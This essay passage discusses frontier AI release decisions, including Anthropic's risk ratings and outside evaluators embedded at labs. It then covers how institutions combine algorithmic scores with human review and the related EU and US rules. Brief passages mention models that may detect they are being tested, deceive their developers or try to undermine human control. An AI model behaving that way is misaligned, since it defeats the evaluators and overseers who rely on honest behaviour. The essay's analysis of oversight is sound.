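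Besides ambiguous tests, Anthropic's reasons included slow government action and safeguards that one company may be unable to build. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, to be "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

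Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) gave its ratings in words. The company rated the risk from automated research as "very low", the risks from sabotage by AI and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. It assessed both marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to that from other companies' models, and absolute risk, which is the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

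A model's marginal risk can be much smaller than the total risk from all such models. Suppose five companies offer equally helpful models, which together create a 5% chance of a catastrophe. If one company withdrew its model, a would-be attacker would use another's, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero even though the total is still 5%. Reporting both figures at least shows this gap. Anthropic concluded that its work passed a societal cost-benefit test because staying in business let it do potentially beneficial things, such as informing the public about AI. That may be right, but it is a value judgement, and Anthropic benefits from reaching that conclusion.

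Critics think the new flexibility weakens the commitments. Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, told *Time* magazine that without clear thresholds, danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. For its updated review, METR used five passages missing from the public version of the report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, so readers of the public version couldn't have checked the argument as thoroughly.

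This criticism overstates how fixed the old rules were. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Thresholds have kept changing since. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerned damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. By July, damage comparable to COVID-19 was enough, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But it now also required AI that could stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which probably makes it harder to reach. Anthropic had revised this threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it launched its next major model. The timing doesn't prove that the launch influenced the change, but outsiders can see the timing because the company logs its revisions.

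Some of those revisions strengthened outside checks. Since April, a trust that helps choose Anthropic's board has been able to request external reviews of Risk Reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and, according to Anthropic's policy page, was still current on 2 December.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, in August 2026, ran to 186 pages. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its past assessment of known weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters. An argument that safeguards make a capable model safe depends on the company knowing whether the safeguards are working.

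In its *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the higher misalignment rating to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company also raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" in February to "low". It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the models could help somebody with basic training make a known weapon but couldn't replace rare experts. Capability thresholds therefore still matter in its decisions. But Anthropic doesn't define "low" numerically, so outsiders can't tell how much the estimated risk has risen or how far it is from a level that would stop a release.

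### Should release decisions use numbers?

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they address the harm itself, but harder to evaluate reliably. One advantage of this approach is that people can make the speculative risk estimates when no launch is pending.

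The proposal assumes that a company can measure capability fairly well. Anthropic's experience with biology weakens that assumption, since quick tests stopped distinguishing dangerous models from safe ones and slower tests finished too late. The compromise still seems sensible where good tests exist, but it doesn't help much once models pass all of them.

Others want more quantification. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Simeon Campos and colleagues, mostly at the French nonprofit SaferAI, argue that developers should adopt the methods of older high-risk industries. A developer would first state how much risk it will tolerate, then work out the measured strength of safeguards required at each measured level of capability. Analysts can model the route to a harm step by step, from an attacker's first attempt to the damage, and estimate how much AI helps at each step. As with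 reactors and rockets, nobody can check the resulting risk estimate against a long record of outcomes, but critics can at least dispute individual steps.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, have a more basic objection. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) argues that companies, in their policies, assume they can recognise danger in time and know which safeguards will be enough. In MIRI's view, nobody understands these systems well enough to do that, and a more detailed calculation wouldn't provide that understanding.

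The cut-off formula helps to explain why the two camps disagree so strongly. If a catastrophe is a million times as bad as a successful release is good, a company should release a model only if the probability of catastrophe is below about one in a million. No existing test or model of AI risk could show that the probability is that low. If the worst realistic outcome is a thousand times as bad, the cut-off is about one in a thousand, and rough estimates may be of some use. MIRI's objection is strongest for models that could escape human control altogether. It is less persuasive for a modest update that the developer can withdraw, although the GPT-4o case shows that companies may misjudge which updates are modest.

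### The pace of releases

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. METR had about three weeks with early versions of OpenAI's o3 model and noted that this was a relatively short time for its evaluation. In an answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received both early versions of o3 and the final candidates for launch. These accounts are compatible, because assessors can receive early versions of a model and still have little time to test them.

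A shorter testing period doesn't always mean less testing, because a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. But it can't speed up a laboratory trial with human volunteers, and people need time to investigate a strange result.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how little time there is to gather slow evidence. It launched *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* on 9 June, the 5.1 versions 12 weeks later on 1 September, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* just under 10 weeks after that, on 9 November. A six-month study that began with the June launch would still have been running when both later versions came out. Even the Risk Reports go out of date quickly. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier.

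A developer can release a model sooner without weakening its safeguards. To release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly", Anthropic set its filters to be cautious and accepted that they would wrongly refuse more harmless requests. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Cautious filters help against misuse through filtered products, but not against dangers that they don't detect or that arise inside the company before release.

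### Embedded outside evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. By then, the company may have used the model internally for a long time, and some of the worst failures could happen during that period. Much also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, adds that models may detect they are being tested.

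METR had already tried another approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models. Because this kind of assessment isn't tied to any one launch date, a reviewer isn't the last obstacle to a release that everyone else wants.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work on site with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Under the terms he reported, Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions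 in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

In the first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used those categories to redact most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This concern is reasonable, and METR's disclosure is useful, but the public still has to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

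OpenAI announced a more limited arrangement with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff and can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally. However, Transluce takes no payment, can disclose which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

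Transluce says that this is not comparable to employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's commitment. He also quotes a restriction that bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

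Anthropic compared its arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks. SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point seems the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their findings, and the law gives the regulator powers to act on those findings. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that the field has no settled source of funding.

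Evaluators without legal powers can still make a careless release more damaging to a company's reputation, especially if they can disclose what the company refused to show them. But the published terms cover access and disclosure, not any power to stop a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

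## Ways of combining scores and judgement

An institution that uses both a score and a reviewer has to decide what the reviewer can change. The reviewer might be allowed to change one input to the formula, the decision in certain cases, or only the approvals.

### Letting a formula weigh the expert's rating

One design has the expert rate each case without seeing the score, then uses a formula to combine the rating with the recorded facts. It suits experts who notice relevant details but combine them poorly, like the doctors whose observations of Hodgkin's biopsies predicted survival although their overall ratings didn't. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes the gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgements as well documented.

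Averaging a formula's risk estimate with an expert's works much better when their errors are independent. Suppose the formula is typically off by 8 percentage points and the expert by 10, and neither is biased. If their errors are unrelated, the average is typically off by only 6.4 points. But if the expert mostly reads the same file as the formula, their errors might have a correlation of 0.8. The average is then typically off by 8.5 points, and no weighting of the two would beat the formula alone. It is therefore better to ask the expert about something the formula leaves out, such as how credible a business plan is.

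Weighted averaging works badly in "broken-leg" cases, where the expert knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Suppose the formula puts an applicant's risk at 60%, but the expert discovers that the bad debts belong to somebody else with the same name and puts the risk at 2%. If the expert's rating has 40% of the weight, the combined estimate is still about 37%. An expert who knows the weights may also exaggerate to get the result they want, much as some loan officers re-entered an applicant's expenses until the loan passed.

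### Sorting cases between the score and people

An institution can also let the score decide the clear cases and send the rest to people. Some evidence from earlier sections favours this. Rambachan found that giving an algorithm only the bail decisions at the extremes of risk never made the results worse, and Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most X-rays should go to either the AI or a radiologist, but not both.

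In "learning to defer", developers train a model to choose which cases to hand over. The simplest versions hand over the cases where the model is least confident. More sophisticated ones also predict where the person will go wrong. Let m be the chance that the model is wrong about a case, h the chance that the person is wrong, and c the cost of the person's time, measured in errors. The model should hand over the case if

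m > h + c

If the model has a 30% chance of being wrong and the person 35%, the model should keep the case, however unsure it is.

This rule assumes that h stays the same whatever other cases the person receives. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Too Much of the Same*. They first ran three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only about 3% of the scans in the training data showed a collapsed lung. When the methods passed about a tenth of all scans to the reviewer, they passed on 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. This is sensible, since models' predictions tend to be less certain for conditions that are rare in their training data, but it means that the reviewer's cases can have a very different mix from the incoming cases.

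The researchers then asked 226 people recruited online to sort 150 galaxy images that a model had handed over into "smooth" and "non-smooth". When half of the images were smooth, people recognised 72% of the smooth ones. When 90% were smooth, they recognised only 62%. Similarly, they recognised a smaller share of the non-smooth images when most were non-smooth. This may be because people expected a mixture and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the uneven groups, the longer such a run lasted, the more likely people were to be wrong when they switched.

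Nobody had told the participants what mix of cases to expect or whether their answers were right, and an experienced radiologist might not make this mistake. Other research has found the opposite problem: airport screeners and mammogram readers miss more targets when targets are rare. Warning reviewers that their cases may be mostly of one kind takes little effort and might help.

A worse failure occurs when the score wrongly classes a case as clear-cut, because no person then sees it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that automated systems often fail to detect cases they can't handle. An institution can check for these errors by having people review a random sample of the automatic decisions. If they find no errors in 200 decisions, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%.

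### One-way vetoes

Under a one-way veto, a person may block an approval but may not grant one that the score refuses. The lender in the earlier example gains 1 on a good loan, loses 19 on a default and has a cut-off of 5%. Its score approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, 16 of whom would default, and refuses the other 200, 34 of whom would default. Reviewers then veto 40 of the 800 approved applicants, including 6 of the 16 who would default.

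| | Score alone | Score with veto |
|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 800 | 760 |
| False approvals | 16 | 10 |
| False refusals | 166 | 200 |

The vetoes prevent 6 defaults, which saves 6 × 19 = 114, and give up 34 by rejecting 34 good loans. The lender therefore gains 80, even though 85% of the vetoes were wrong. The vetoes would lose money if a default cost less than about 5.7 times the gain on a good loan.

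The lender could also have refused 40 more people by tightening its cut-off. The riskiest approved applicants have a default risk of just under 5%, so about two of those 40 would have defaulted. Reviewers who catch six defaulters do better than a stricter cut-off, but reviewers who caught only one would do worse.

Because of the same costs, the lender might not let reviewers approve applicants who were refused on their scores. If reviewers picked from these applicants at random, 83% would repay, but the lender needs more than 95% to repay, so it would lose heavily. Where a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval, reviewers should be able to veto refusals instead of approvals. Under the rules of Medicare's WISeR pilot, software can't refuse a treatment unless a clinician agrees.

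The case for one-way vetoes rests more on this kind of arithmetic than on trials, and they have two weaknesses. The 34 good applicants never get the chance to prove the reviewers wrong, so reviewers may become steadily more cautious without noticing. And a veto does little good if its holder gives in to pressure, as Thiokol's managers did on the night before the Challenger launch.

### Keeping the reviewer alert

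One popular idea is to make reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the score. Schlicker and colleagues found that this didn't help doctors notice a failing AI. It may still be worth doing, because it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought without the score. The institution can use that record to test whether seeing the score improves decisions, or to combine the reviewer's judgement and the score with a formula.

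An institution can also plant test cases with known errors to measure how many a reviewer catches. Airport security adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. A reviewer whose system is right 99% of the time sees only about ten real errors in 1,000 cases. If the institution makes one case in 20 a test, it gets 50 more errors to count. A reviewer who catches 30 of those 50 has an estimated catch rate of 60%, give or take 14 points.

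Planted errors make checking feel less pointless, because reviewers have something to find most days. But reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes, or start to distrust good advice. A court can't give a judge false information about a real defendant, though it could build exercises from closed cases.

Reviewers also need to find out how their cases ended. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that people with AI advice usually did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 studies behind that result and found that most gave participants no chance to learn. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten of the 74 told participants the correct answers afterwards in any condition.

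With feedback, the combination scored +0.12 against the better of the human or AI alone, compared with −0.17 without feedback. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak. When the AI also explained its answers, the gap was larger, at about +0.3 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may help only people who can check whether it tends to be right.

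No study in the set assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies might account for the pattern. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Their result is still a good reason not to treat the earlier average as a fixed limit on what people working with AI can do.

Lenders and courts will find it hard to copy the conditions in those experiments, because they learn outcomes late and only for the cases they approve. Training on old cases removes the delay, but the outcomes for people who were refused are still missing.

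### An admissions experiment with two equally good scores

Institutions could also show how uncertain a score is, for example by giving a range, so that reviewers don't read too much into small differences. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* provides some indirect evidence from a field experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 cycle. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate and differed only in which past years they had learned from, then chose at random which model's score to display for each application. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and those scores were about two points apart on average.

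The officers never saw both scores or any measure of uncertainty. The experiment therefore tested whether an arbitrary choice of model affects who gets in, but did not test whether disclosing the uncertainty would change decisions.

Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be luck. The data rule out an effect much above one point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so one point would have raised their chances by about a quarter. The officers clearly weren't following the score mechanically, but the score may have had a modest influence.

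The decision-makers may have mostly ignored the score, or used it while sensibly discounting small differences. The experiment can't show which. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, with no cut-off. If it had admitted everyone above a fixed score, the choice between two equally good models would have decided the outcome for many applicants. Avoiding this is an advantage of having people decide, but people who ignore the score also lose any useful information in it.

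### Holding the process to account

An institution should fix its cut-off, model version and definition of a bad outcome before it sees how the current cases score. It can allow changes later, but should apply them only to new cases. This rule wouldn't have stopped JPMorgan from adopting a faulty model, but its traders couldn't have used the model to get back under a limit they had already exceeded.

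Reviewers should also write down their reasons for each override, in enough detail to be tested later. A bank with 500 recorded overrides can check whether "a relative will help with payments" predicts repayment and whether "seemed evasive" predicts default. Angelova and colleagues had to infer from court data that the weaker judges gave too much weight to a missing phone number. Written reasons might have revealed this sooner, if the judges knew their own reasons. Reviewers may also override less to avoid the paperwork, which is good only if the overrides they drop are the bad ones.

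Institutions need to score the cases where reviewers agree with a rule as well as their overrides, though many would probably check only the overrides. Suppose a rule gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. One reviewer overrides it 50 times and is right 40 times. Another overrides it 150 times and is right 90 times. The first reviewer's overrides are more accurate, at 80% against 60%, but both reviewers leave 70 errors. The first wrongly overrides the rule 10 times and misses 60 of its errors, while the second wrongly overrides it 60 times and misses 10.

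The scoring should also compare groups of applicants. The admissions paper cites two studies with opposite results. In Allegheny County, the gap between the shares of Black and White children investigated would have been 20 percentage points under the algorithm alone, and call workers reduced it to 9. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a comparable White defendant.

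Selective labels limit all of these methods, because outcomes are known only for approved cases. A lender can afford to approve a small random sample of applicants just beyond its cut-off to see whether they repay. A court or an aviation regulator can't run that experiment, but a court can compare officials who receive similar cases, as in the bail research.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rules cover most credit scoring of individuals and many hiring tools. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed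 that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act generally requires two people to separately confirm a match when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other features. Separate checks are better than having people work side by side, as the pairs in Skitka's experiment did, making about as many errors as individuals. But both people will still know what the system suggested.

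The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so having an employee sign each refusal may not be enough to avoid the restriction. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked the bureau to explain it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument could leave applicants without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the bureau wouldn't have to. The law still allows such decisions in some circumstances, for example with the person's explicit consent, but the person can then ask for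 a human to intervene.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the approaches of two American states. California's rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, cover only systems that replace human decision-making. A system falls outside them if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law, which takes effect on the same day, also covers systems that assist a person, provided they "materially influence" the decision.

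Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November under which the state presumes that a candidate's AI score materially influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or during the decision. Staney (2026) quotes the rules in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. In an example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review, whereas a manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list can't.

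An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer analysed substantial other information and had enough time, expertise and authority to do so. If it can't, a rejected candidate is entitled within 30 days to an explanation of the tool's role and can ask for a human review, in which AI "may not assist". Companies can decline that request in circumstances the rules specify, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce had asked the state to narrow the presumption and allow at least twelve months to comply (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). In early December the rules still weren't final, and a court had put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

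Colorado's demand for evidence makes sense, because having a person in the process often adds little. In the EDPS paper's example, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's outside advisers had no power to change how it used the algorithm. In an experiment cited in the admissions paper, people monitoring an automated system were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate, a problem that giving them time and authority wouldn't have fixed.

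The Colorado rules also give employers that want to avoid the law's duties a reason to collect disagreements with the AI, whether or not those disagreements are right. Staney notes that one accepted form of evidence is that the employer made a decision "not consistent with" the AI's output. In the hiring studies that Kuncel and colleagues pooled, formulas predicted job performance considerably better than experts did, so some of these disagreements will probably lead to worse hires. The law is mainly meant to let people understand and contest decisions, and it may achieve that. But an employer could satisfy every item on the list without knowing whether its reviewers choose better people than it would get by following the score.
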